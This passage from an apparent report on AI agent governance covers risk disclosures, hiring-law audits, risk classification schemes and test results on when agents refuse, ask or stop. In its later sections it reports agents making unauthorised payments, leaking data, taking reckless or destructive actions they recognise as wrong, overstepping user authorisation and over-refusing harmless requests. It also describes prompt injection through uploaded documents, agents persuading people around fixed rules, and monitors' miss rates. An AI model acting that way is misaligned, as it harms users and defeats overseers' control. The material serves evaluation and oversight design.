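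Two incidents at Alphabet, Google's parent company, show how the comparison works. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet had already named that type of risk in its filings, so the incident counts as covered. That month, changes to Google's search engine also cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Alphabet didn't mention that type of risk in its filings before or after the changes.

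In half of the 1,901 incidents, the company did not name the type of risk involved, either before the incident or in its next report. Coverage depended strongly on who was harmed. Filings covered 67% of system failures, which include errors, breakdowns and security attacks, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation and damage to the news media.

Allmendinger and colleagues attribute this gap to what the law requires companies to disclose. A system failure can cost the company money through lawsuits or lost customers, so it matters to investors, whereas harm to the public often costs the company nothing. Company size probably matters too. Amazon's filings had named the relevant risk in only 8 of 150 incidents, perhaps because no single AI failure makes much difference to a business that large. An agent could send many customers the wrong refund without affecting Amazon's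 share price.

Coverage has improved. The share of incidents whose risk type went unmentioned fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But most of the new text is general. In its annual report of January 2026, for example, Meta warns of "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents". That may alert an investor, but a user can't learn from it what Meta's agents will refuse to do or when they will stop.

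Companies also rarely update these warnings after an incident. Where a filing had already covered the type of risk, the company left the passage unchanged after 45% of incidents and made edits that added nothing about that risk after another 44%. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents.

Companies' filings had named the type of risk before 58% of incidents in which the company had supplied the AI system, but before 24% of those in which it had only deployed someone else's. This fits the concern that deployers treat an agent's risks as the supplier's responsibility. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest another explanation, that deployers rely on general warnings about defective products. The sample is also unusual because five very large companies account for 76% of the incidents.

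The study covers AI of every kind, including Tesla's driver-assistance features, so it doesn't measure how well companies disclose the risks of agents in particular. Its matching is generous, because a filing counts if it names the right type of risk, even if it doesn't name the product that failed. The study also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

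Compulsory disclosure can still change behaviour. The paper cites research on American mines, where injuries fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Unlike those records, most of the AI passages warn about what might happen rather than report past events. A rule modelled on the mining one would require a deployer to publish, for example, how many times someone had to halt its agent that year.

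### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It covers automated hiring tools rather than agents as such, but it is a rare test of compulsory public disclosure by deployers, in this case employers. An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

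The audit reports an "impact ratio", which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If the tool selects 50% of male applicants and 40% of female applicants, the ratio for women is 40 divided by 50, or 0.8. This requirement is more specific than anything in the frontier developers' frameworks, because two auditors with the same data should get the same number.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted one. They also found 13 notices to candidates.

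This doesn't show that the other 95% broke the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that the law had made employers wary of them. Others may have decided that the law didn't cover their tool, which employers have "unfettered discretion" to do, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). An employer could reason, for example, that its recruiters make the decisions and the software only advises them. A visitor to an employer's website can't tell whether the employer has no tool, has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or is breaking the law.

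More audits appeared later. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 public audits from the law's first 16 months and reported extensive difficulty in identifying them. A compliance rate can't be calculated from that total, because nobody knows how many employers should have published an audit.

The audits also leave out important information. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the rules don't specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it. If a tool ranks candidates fairly but recruiters read only the first page of results, an audit of the tool could look good even though the process treats some groups badly. The rules also allow an employer, in some circumstances, to rely on data from other employers' use of the tool. Both problems are worse for agents, because each deployer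 chooses its own permissions and approval settings.

Consumer Reports' *New Research*, which describes a joint study with Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute, concluded that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits the law requires. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and found that the law had not created an effective auditing system, partly because it did not define key terms clearly.

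Enforcement was weak too. Columbia News Service reported maximum penalties of $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, which are small sums for a large employer. In a review published in December 2025, New York's state comptroller called enforcement by the responsible city department "ineffective" and criticised how it handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 potential violations where the department had found one. The violations were not proven, but the difference is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases.

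According to the comptroller's summary, which the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished, the department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers hadn't disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit. Complaints can't fill this gap, because applicants who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to complain. Dishonest employers therefore have a reason to publish nothing.

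### Public registers and empty entries

Governments have applied similar rules to themselves. Under the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies are expected to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions about them. The government made this a requirement for central departments in 2024, through policy rather than a dedicated law. The form has sections on human review, appeals and risks, so a completed record comes much closer to covering the five categories than a New York bias audit does. But the register contains only what departments declare.

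New York City's register of AI tools used by city agencies has the same weakness. A state review in August 2026 criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own tools, according to City & State (2026). The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools, which could mean that agencies are reporting more fully or just using more AI.

Requiring an answer from organisations that have nothing to declare would help. An employer would have to write "We use no automated tools to screen applicants", or "We use one, but the law doesn't cover it because a recruiter reads every application." Either sentence might be false, but an inspector could check it against the company's software contracts, which isn't possible when the employer publishes nothing. An honest employer would only have to write one sentence a year.

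The same rule would suit agents. Staufer and colleagues had to write "None found" for most safety fields because developers hadn't published enough for them to know the answer. A deployer knows its own settings, so it can give a definite answer. If the wholesaler's invoice agent has no automatic halt, the wholesaler should write "None" in its disclosure so that its suppliers can decide how closely to check their payments.

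## How an agent's risk is classified before deployment

A risk class is a category of likely impact that determines which safeguards an agent needs. The three main ways to assign one before deployment are by the agent's purpose, as in the EU, by its score on a questionnaire, as in Canada's government, and by the agent's own properties, such as its permissions, as in Singapore's guidance. The same agent can be high-risk under one method and fairly low-risk under another, so a label such as "Level II" means little unless the organisation names its method.

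### Classification by use: the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first is AI in regulated products that need an outside safety check. The second, which matters more for office agents, is AI for a closed list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Legislators based these classes on an abstract assessment of risk, as *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains. A company therefore starts by checking whether its system's use is on the list, rather than by estimating how dangerous the system is.

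An agent's risk class depends on its intended purpose, which is the use the developer describes in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. According to the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a company can't lower the class simply by adding a human reviewer. An L1 agent and an L5 agent with the same purpose therefore start in the same class.

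A system on the list can still avoid the high-risk class if it meets one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
- It improves work that a person has already finished, for instance by flagging contradictions.
- It detects patterns in people's past decisions, such as a teacher's inconsistent grading, without replacing their judgement.
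- It prepares for an assessment, for instance by finding the relevant legal provisions for a caseworker.

The European Commission interprets these conditions narrowly. An agent that files visa documents into fixed folders could qualify for an exemption, but one that labels them "useful" or "less useful" could not. A system on the list cannot be exempt if it profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their health, finances or reliability. A company also cannot split a decision among several agents and claim an exemption for each, because the Commission would treat the linked agents as one system.

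Developers themselves decide whether an exemption applies. They must document their reasons and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendments kept this registration but simplified the information required, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. Authorities can overrule developers and fine those that misclassify a system to avoid their duties.

### Classification by score: Canada's questionnaire

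Canadian federal departments must score any automated system that makes or supports an administrative decision, even if an officer has the final say. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, in its version of May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The calculation has four steps:

1. Add up the risk points to get the raw impact score. The maximum is 169: 55 for data, 52 for impact, 22 for the project, 17 for the system, 15 for the algorithm and 8 for the type of decision.
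2. Add up the mitigation points, to a maximum of 77, for measures such as consultation, audit trails and a way to challenge decisions.
3. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, which takes 62 points, deduct 15% from the raw impact score. Otherwise deduct nothing.
4. Divide the result by 169. Level I goes up to 25%, Level II to 50% and Level III to 75%. Anything higher is Level IV.

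Suppose a system has a raw score of 90, which is 53% of the maximum and puts it at Level III. It stays there with 61 mitigation points, but with 62 its score falls to 76.5, or 45% of the maximum, and it drops to Level II. The deduction can never lower a system by more than one level.

Higher levels bring more duties. Systems at Levels II to IV must undergo peer review, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The level also determines the extent of human involvement and, according to the law firm Osler, can affect requirements for staff training, contingency plans and senior approval. Whatever the level, the department must publish its final results before the system goes into production. Canada's scheme is unusually open because anyone can read why a system received its level.

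The weighting is debatable. A system that scored the maximum for both impact and type of decision would get only 60 points for the two, or 36%, which is Level II. It would almost certainly score more points elsewhere, but the data questions alone carry nearly as much weight as those two areas together. Departments are also instructed to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so a department that knows little about its supplier's system can get a lower risk score than one that investigated and found problems.

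### Classification by properties: Singapore's factors

IMDA assesses risk by both how bad a failure would be and how likely it is. Its factors suit agents better than the other two methods do because most of them concern what the agent can access and change. Most of the examples below are IMDA's.

| Factor | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance for error | Summarising internal meetings | Carrying out financial transactions |
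| Sensitive data | Public information only | Customers' personal data |
| Scope of actions | Can only read a database | Can change it |
| Reversibility | Scheduling a meeting | Emailing people outside the company |
| External systems | Trusted internal sources | The open web |
| Autonomy | Follows a set procedure | Chooses every step |
| Task complexity | Extracting action points from a transcript | Applying a nuanced data-sharing policy |
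| Supplier | Built in-house | Vendor that reveals little |
| System complexity | One agent with a fixed sequence of steps | Several agents that hand work to one another |

Access to external systems counts towards both severity and likelihood. An agent can leak data to an outside service or pick up malicious instructions there. For complicated systems, IMDA recommends tracing how untrusted data could move from one step to the next.

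IMDA doesn't assign points or levels to these factors, so each company has to build its own scale. Dayos, whose IT agent has three tiers of permission, put 60% of its tickets in the lowest tier, 30% in the middle and 10% in the highest. Another company could weigh the same factors differently and let its agent handle far more or far less without an engineer. Two companies' risk classes are therefore hard to compare unless both publish their reasoning.

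### High-impact AI in US federal agencies

American federal agencies use a single category rather than a scale. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, classifies AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to important services. The category also covers critical infrastructure and strategic assets. As in the EU, a system can fall into it with or without human oversight.

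The memorandum lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including decisions on benefits and the detection of benefit fraud. An official who thinks a listed system isn't high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary. High-impact systems need testing, an impact assessment and continuing monitoring. Someone inside the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them, but agencies should still follow these practices where practicable.

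### An agent that sorts benefit applications

A fictional public benefits office receives more sickness-benefit claims than its staff can process promptly. Its agent reads each application and the attached medical records, ranks the claims by urgency and flags possible fraud. The agent can change a claim's place in the queue but can't reject a claim, pay one or contact an applicant, and a caseworker makes every decision.

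In the EU this agent is high-risk, even though a caseworker makes the final decision. The European Commission lists prioritising claims by eligibility and flagging them for fraud checks as examples of high-risk uses, because both affect who gets a benefit and when. The agent probably doesn't qualify for an exemption, since it evaluates applicants' health and reliability. If it only worked out which team should handle each claim, it would fall outside the high-risk use.

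In Canada, the agent's level depends on its total score. If the office's answers gave it the 90 points in the earlier example, it would be at Level III, or Level II with enough mitigation. Real scores can be lower. One tool helps decide which claims staff look at next for Employment Insurance, the country's unemployment benefit. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for that tool show a raw score of 30 and Level I, the lowest level, which required neither peer review nor notice to claimants. The comparison isn't exact, because officers use the tool for recalculating existing claims and the department used an earlier version of the questionnaire.

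Under Singapore's factors, medical records and a low tolerance for error raise the severity, while the narrow permissions reduce it. A wrong queue position is easy to correct in the database, but an applicant who misses a rent payment while waiting may not recover as easily. The agent has no web access, but it reads documents that strangers upload, so an applicant could use prompt injection to move a claim up the queue.

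| Method | Ranks claims and flags fraud | Only routes claims to a team | What drives the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | High-risk | Not high-risk | Influence on access to the benefit |
| Canada | Level II or III with the invented score | Fewer impact points, similar data points | The total score |
| Singapore | No official class; sensitive data, narrow permissions | Nearly the same factors | What the agent can read and change |
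| US federal agencies | Presumed high-impact if staff rely mainly on its output | Probably not high-impact | Whether the output is a principal basis for the decision |

The routing agent shows the main weakness of classifying agents by use. If the office gave it permission to edit payment records, its intended purpose would still be routing, so it could stay outside the EU's high-risk class although one error might now stop someone's income. Singapore's factors would reflect the new danger, but they barely distinguish ranking from routing, even though ranking can do applicants much more harm. An organisation should therefore assess both the use and the permissions, even if the law where it operates requires only one.

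### How often assessors agree

Few studies examine whether different people assign the same system to the same risk class, and those available concern the EU's classes. None tests how consistently separate teams apply Canada's questionnaire or Singapore's factors to the same agent.

*Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) evaluated a tool that classifies AI systems' risk from their documentation. Five experts assessed two open-source systems, a hiring tool and a segmentation tool. All five considered the hiring tool high-risk. For the segmentation tool, three chose high-risk, one thought the Act prohibited it, and one could not tell. The classification tool had labelled the segmentation tool high-risk under the rule about biometric categorisation, but two experts commented that the documentation alone did not support using that rule.

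Two systems are far too few to estimate an error rate, and neither was described as an agent. It is plausible, though, that experts agree when a use is plainly on the list and disagree when they have to guess what the system does. The documents left out most of the 44 facts that the tool looked for, with 38 unknown for one system and 39 for the other.

In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four people sorted 87 of the Act's requirements into categories. Agreement between pairs of them, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.46 to 0.83, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed most about duties to keep documents and least about which requirements pointed to risks specific to AI, which took more judgement. They were classifying legal text, so the figures show only that trained readers can interpret the same Act differently.

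Software can classify risk fairly well from a clear description. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), an automated classifier found 88% of the high-risk scenarios, and 82% of its high-risk labels were correct. The boundary between limited and minimal risk was much less clear, and small changes in wording could move a scenario across it. The researchers generated these scenarios for the test, but a real deployer has to write the description and may leave out a permission that would raise the agent's risk level.

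Practitioners may also need help with the rules themselves. *Self-Service or Not?* (2026) presents a web tool to guide them because applying the Act's classification rules is "far from straightforward". Such a tool could make answers more uniform, but it can't correct a wrong description of the agent. A disclosure should therefore include the facts behind the classification, so that readers who disagree with it can reach their own conclusion.

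### Agents with no fixed use

A general-purpose agent is hard to classify by use. The same assistant might book a meeting room and summarise a benefit claim, so its developer can reasonably object that there is no single use to classify.

The European Commission's draft guidelines give developers a strong reason to be specific about what a system is for. If they market it as suitable for almost anything and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of its intended purpose. A single exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertisements show the system screening job applicants.

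It is better to classify each deployment separately, because the developer can't know that a benefits office will use its assistant to rank claims, but the office does. The American definition already applies to a particular use of AI by an agency. A company that uses one assistant in three departments might then have three risk classes, each with its own permissions and safeguards.

This reply is weaker when nobody decides on the use in advance. Suppose the office gives every caseworker a general assistant with access to email and case files, and one caseworker starts asking it which claims look suspicious. The office now has a fraud-detection system that no manager approved. The office could block such requests, or classify the assistant by the most serious use that its permissions make realistic. The second option will overstate the risk of many assistants, but that is reasonable when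 they have access to everyone's medical records. Offices that find the resulting safeguards too burdensome can remove that access.

### When a class goes out of date

Like an autonomy level, a risk class can go out of date. Six months after the assessment, the benefits office might let its agent close incomplete applications and email the applicants. The EU label would still be "high-risk", so a reader who saw only the label wouldn't know that the agent had become more dangerous. Reassessing the agent under Singapore's factors would show that the scope of its actions was wider and its mistakes were harder to reverse.

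The usual approach is to reassess an agent's risk after certain changes. Canadian departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before production, to check that the result matches what they built. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* then requires updates on a schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes. Vought defines a "significant modification" as one that alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documents misleading. That definition includes changes in the conditions of use, which is sensible because an agent can become riskier when a new group starts relying on it.

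Words such as "significant" leave a lot of room for a team that is in a hurry. A list of specific triggers is easier to check:

- The agent gains a tool, a data source or permission to change something it could previously only read.
- Someone removes an approval gate or raises its limit.
- The supplier replaces the underlying model.
- Staff start using the agent for a new purpose or a new group of people.
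- An incident or near-miss reveals a risk that the assessment left out.

Some changes on this list don't need a full assessment. If the office adds a read-only holiday calendar, a dated note that the risk class is unaffected should be enough. Model replacements are harder to handle because the supplier may make them without telling the deployer. A deployer can ask for advance notice in its contract, and a fixed review date provides some protection if the notice never comes.

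Classification methods change over time. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat questionnaire had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, so a score of 30 on that version isn't directly comparable with a score of 30 on the current one. Organisations should record which version they used.

### What the disclosure should state

A useful statement of risk class gives the class, the method, the assessor, the date, the deciding factors and the triggers for reassessment. The sample answer for the invoice agent included only the class, the date and the deciding factors. The company's suppliers can't tell from it whose three-class scale was used, whether the person who built the agent also assessed it, or what would trigger a reassessment.

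Every method described here relies heavily on the organisation's own answers, so it matters who the assessor is. The deployer need not publish an employee's name, but it should state the assessor's role and whether that person helped to build the agent. It should also list the factors that decided the risk class, including any that count against the chosen class, such as access to medical records.

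For the benefits agent, a complete statement could be this short:

> This agent is high-risk under the EU AI Act (public benefits), based on the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026. Our internal audit team, which did not build the agent, assessed it on 3 November 2026. The agent ranks claims, flags possible fraud and reads medical records. It cannot reject or pay a claim, or contact an applicant. We will reassess it before any change to its model, tools, permissions or purpose, after any incident, and by 3 November 2027 at the latest.

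## Tests of when agents refuse, ask a human or stop

A risk class can require an approval gate, but someone has to test whether the agent asks when it should. Developers' published tests cover refusing and asking more fully than stopping. Agents ask before almost every payment in ordinary tests but do less well in tests that developers make difficult. Few results include how often an agent asks unnecessarily, so it is hard to tell good judgement from constant asking.

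### Three layers that control an agent

Refusing, asking and stopping can each come from the model's training and instructions, from fixed rules in the surrounding software, or from a separate monitor that checks the agent's actions. The invoice agent could have all of these controls:

| Behaviour | Training and instructions | Fixed rule | Separate monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The model declines to pay an invoice that looks forged | The software blocks payments to accounts not on the supplier list | A second model blocks a payment that nobody requested |
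| Ask | The model asks about two invoices with the same number | The software holds every payment above $500 | A second model sends an unusual payment to the accounts manager |
| Stop | The model ends the task when it loses permission | The software ends the run after two failed payments | A second model pauses a run that looks suspicious |

Fixed rules are the most predictable layer. The $500 limit applies however persuasive the invoice is, but it wouldn't block a forged invoice for $300. A trained model might detect the forgery, although Shavit and colleagues point out that developers can't guarantee how a model will behave. They also warn that a capable agent could get around a fixed rule by persuading a person to take the forbidden action for it. A monitor can use context, as the model does, but it also makes mistakes.

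Test results for a model with a particular safeguard don't carry over to a product that lacks it. For example, Anthropic found that its Opus 5 model handled harmful requests better on the company's chat site, where it receives safety instructions, than through the API without them. A business that builds an agent through the API has to write and test its own instructions.

### When asking is worth the cost

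Shavit and colleagues leave open how a deployer should decide which actions need approval. A deployer could start by comparing expected costs. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, L the loss if a wrong action goes through, r the chance that a reviewer catches the error, and c the cost of a review.

If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is p × L. If a human reviews the action, some errors still get through, so the expected cost is (1 − r) × p × L, plus c for the review. Asking is therefore cheaper when:

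**r × p × L > c**

Suppose 2% of the invoice agent's proposed payments are wrong, and each wrong payment loses the full amount. A clerk who reviews the payments catches 60% of the errors, and each review costs $6 of the clerk's time. Reviewing a $4,000 invoice prevents an average loss of 0.6 × 0.02 × $4,000 = $48, well above the cost of the review. Reviewing a $200 invoice prevents an average loss of $2.40, which is less than the review costs. The break-even point is $6 ÷ (0.6 × 0.02) = $500, which is the threshold in the invoice agent's sample disclosure.

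This threshold is only as accurate as the estimate of p. The 2% average could combine a 0.5% error rate for long-standing suppliers, where the right threshold is $2,000, with a 10% rate for new ones, where it is $100. With a single limit of $500, the clerk wastes time on familiar suppliers, and the agent pays a new supplier's $300 invoice without review. A $6 review of that invoice would have saved $18 on average. The agent's own confidence is a poor estimate of p unless someone has compared it with past errors.

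The value of p also depends on whether the reviewer is approving a single step or a whole task. Shavit and colleagues note that rare errors compound over a long sequence of actions. If each step has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, a 50-step task has a 39% chance of at least one error. A deployer that used the 1% figure to decide whether a human should check the whole task would request review far too rarely.

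L is harder to estimate when an action is irreversible. A mistaken $4,000 payment might cost $50 in staff time if the supplier reliably returns overpayments, but it could cost the full $4,000 if the money goes to a fraudster. An agent that uses the invoice amount for L will be too cautious when paying the reliable supplier, and one that assumes it can always recover the money will take too much risk when the recipient is a fraudster.

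The formula also gives a rare disaster the same weight as frequent small losses with the same expected total. A 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $1 million gives 0.6 × 0.00001 × $1,000,000 = $6, so the review just breaks even. A wholesaler that would go bankrupt after such a loss should pay for the review anyway. Other losses, such as leaking a patient's records, have no agreed price. For actions that risk such losses, a fixed approval gate is better than a calculation.

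Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* reaches a similar conclusion without a formula. It argues that the need for controls depends on an action's stakes, its reversibility and what the agent's design lets it do. Design matters because an agent that chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions can fail in less obvious ways, which makes p harder to estimate.

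### Missed and needless escalations

An escalation is missed when an agent acts alone although it should have asked a human, and needless when the agent asks although it could safely have gone ahead. The missed rate is the share of cases needing a human in which the agent didn't ask. The needless rate is the share of all other cases in which it asked.

Either rate alone is easy to make look good. An agent can get a missed rate of zero by asking about every invoice, or a needless rate of zero by never asking.

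Suppose 200 of 10,000 invoices need a human. The agent misses 10% of those, or 20 invoices, and asks needlessly about 5% of the other 9,800, or 490 invoices. Although 5% looks low, 73% of the 670 requests the clerk gets are needless because so few invoices need a human. If the clerk starts approving requests without reading them, r falls and the $500 threshold no longer makes sense. A disclosure should therefore include the miss rate, the needless-request rate and the number of requests.

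Refusal results can also mislead if they cover only harmful requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test by SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also blocked 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%, so a biologist with a legitimate question might prefer the older model.

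Anthropic reports a similar trade-off in tests of its coding agent. The Sonnet 5 model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. But Anthropic substantially reduced both reckless actions and needless refusals in Opus 4.8, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

### What a test with no failures proves

An agent that never fails in testing may still have a failure rate above zero. If its true failure rate is q, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of q that makes this chance 5%. When n is reasonably large, that value is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

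OpenAI's cards contain several clean results. Two in this table come from the 2025 ChatGPT Agent card, and the other two come from the 2026 tests of dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, which run on GPT-6 Astra.

| Test with no failures | Trials | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent avoids sharing sensitive data by mistake | 8 | 31% |
| ChatGPT Agent refuses high-stakes decisions based on sensitive personal data | 10 | 26% |
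| Dots adapt to an explicit change of permission | 17 | 16% |
| Dots resist misleading notifications | 151 | 2% |

The first three tests use exact limits because 3/n is slightly too high for such small samples. These agents may be much more reliable than the limits suggest, but the tests are too small to show it. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000, a developer would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. AgentStripes requires five runs per scenario for an approval gate. These runs are useful for finding a faulty gate, but five runs of one scenario without a failure still leave an upper limit of 45% on the failure rate.

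The trials also have to be independent. In one of OpenAI's tests, dots received 500 emails in each of 100 runs, including 166 attacks per run, and none of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. Dividing 3 by 16,600 would give a limit of 0.02% on the success rate per attack, but the attacks may not be independent. Emails in the same run share a context, and an agent that has already seen several suspicious messages may handle the next one differently. Counting each run as one trial gives a much weaker limit of 3% on the chance that a run contains a successful attack.

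In a second test, an attacking model kept rewriting one email in response to the agent's behaviour. All 2,638 attempts, made in 100 chains, failed. The attacker's persistence makes this a demanding test, but the attempts are not all independent, because each one builds on the last.

### How often OpenAI's agents refuse and ask

OpenAI has published confirmation tests for several generations of agent. They measure how often the agent asks the user before taking an action that requires confirmation, so 100% means it never failed to ask. The figures in this table come from the ChatGPT Agent card, which also gives a figure for the earlier Operator agent, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

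| Type of action | Operator (o3 version) | ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial transactions | No figure | 100% | 98% |
| High-stakes communications | No figure | 99.9% | 99% |
| All relevant actions, or general confirmations | 92.1% | 91.0% | 93% |

The tests may not be identical, so the small differences mean little. The results consistently show that agents ask more reliably about payments than about ordinary actions. OpenAI says the 91.0% figure is an underestimate because the test wrongly counted many correct cases as failures. None of the three columns shows how often agents ask needlessly.

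ChatGPT Agent refused 97% of disallowed financial tasks such as gambling, but only 89% of high-stakes ones such as transfers between accounts. Its predecessor, the o3 version of Operator, refused 98% of the high-stakes tasks. A newer agent isn't always more cautious than the one it replaces, so deployers shouldn't assume old test results apply to a new model.

The GPT-5.6 card includes a test in which the agent must finish a difficult task without overwriting a user's changes. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding damage but only 0.44 for both avoiding damage and finishing the task correctly. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5, scored 0.88 and 0.44. The combined score is more useful to a deployer, because an agent that never touches the files would score perfectly for avoiding damage.

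For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI used a harder test. The agent worked in realistic email, messaging, browsing and sales software. The instructions were ambiguous, and some files or accounts were easy to confuse, but every task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the test with and without a written confirmation policy, which sets out when the model should pause and get approval. Users normally get the version with the policy.

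| Result | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised outside communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The written policy prevented about four-fifths of GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions. It made much less difference to Astra, which training had already made more cautious. A company that uses an older or cheaper model therefore benefits more from clear instructions and faces a greater risk if someone deletes them.

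GPT-5.6 Sol's two results for payments also show how much the figures depend on the test. In July, the model asked before 98% of financial transactions, but in September it made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 7.4%, even with the policy in place. The second test measured whether unauthorised transactions happened, not whether the model asked first, and it used cases OpenAI had chosen because they were likely to cause trouble. Both figures can be correct, so a statement such as "The agent asks before 98% of payments" should also describe the payments tested.

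OpenAI found that Astra caused fewer misaligned outcomes than any other frontier model it tested, but it ran this comparison without the confirmation policy and automatic review that its customers usually get. This is a fair way to rank models, but it doesn't compare the whole products that buyers choose between.

Anthropic's models have also improved on tests of destructive actions. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, the failure rate on one test was 25.0% for Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. But Anthropic reports that the later Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal workings indicates that the model recognises these actions as transgressive while taking them. If so, teaching a model which actions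 are wrong won't always prevent them, and deployers still need limits enforced outside the model.

### The classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode

The most complete published error rates for a safeguard of this kind come from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Users tire of approving Claude Code's requests to run commands and change files. Auto mode handles most of them without a human, in three steps:

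1. A fixed list allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file. Narrow permissions that the user has already granted also apply, but auto mode suspends broad ones that would let the agent run almost any code.
2. Changes to files within the project go ahead, because the user can review them through version control.
3. A classifier, which is a separate model, judges everything else, including shell commands and web requests. It begins with a quick yes-or-no decision that favours blocking. If that decision is to block, the classifier reconsiders the action with more careful reasoning.

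Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real "overeager" actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduces needless blocks from 850 to 40 per 10,000 actions but misses more of the dangerous ones. Whether this is a good trade depends on how common dangerous actions are, which Anthropic doesn't report. If 10 in every 10,000 actions were dangerous, the second stage would let through about one more dangerous action and avoid 810 needless blocks. Many developers would accept that for ordinary coding, though probably not for a system that controls a hospital's records.

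The 17% figure is uncertain because it comes from a sample of only 52 actions, about nine of which were missed. The true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The sample also contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. Anthropic gives both rates and the sample sizes, which is more than most developers do. It also warns that auto mode can't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

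In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, a user may ask the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, and the agent may overwrite the project's history. The classifier may identify the overwrite as destructive but still treat the general request as permission for it.

OpenAI's equivalent, called auto-review, has a similar weakness. OpenAI tested it for dots by editing records of real work so that one action became unauthorised, with 30 examples for each type of threat. Auto-review did slightly less well when it was unclear what the user had allowed. Deployers can leave much less room for error by naming actions and limits in their instructions, such as "Pay approved suppliers up to $500 each" instead of "Sort out the invoices".

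When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the task. The system stops the agent and asks the user only after three blocks in a row, or 20 in total. If no user is available, the system ends the process.

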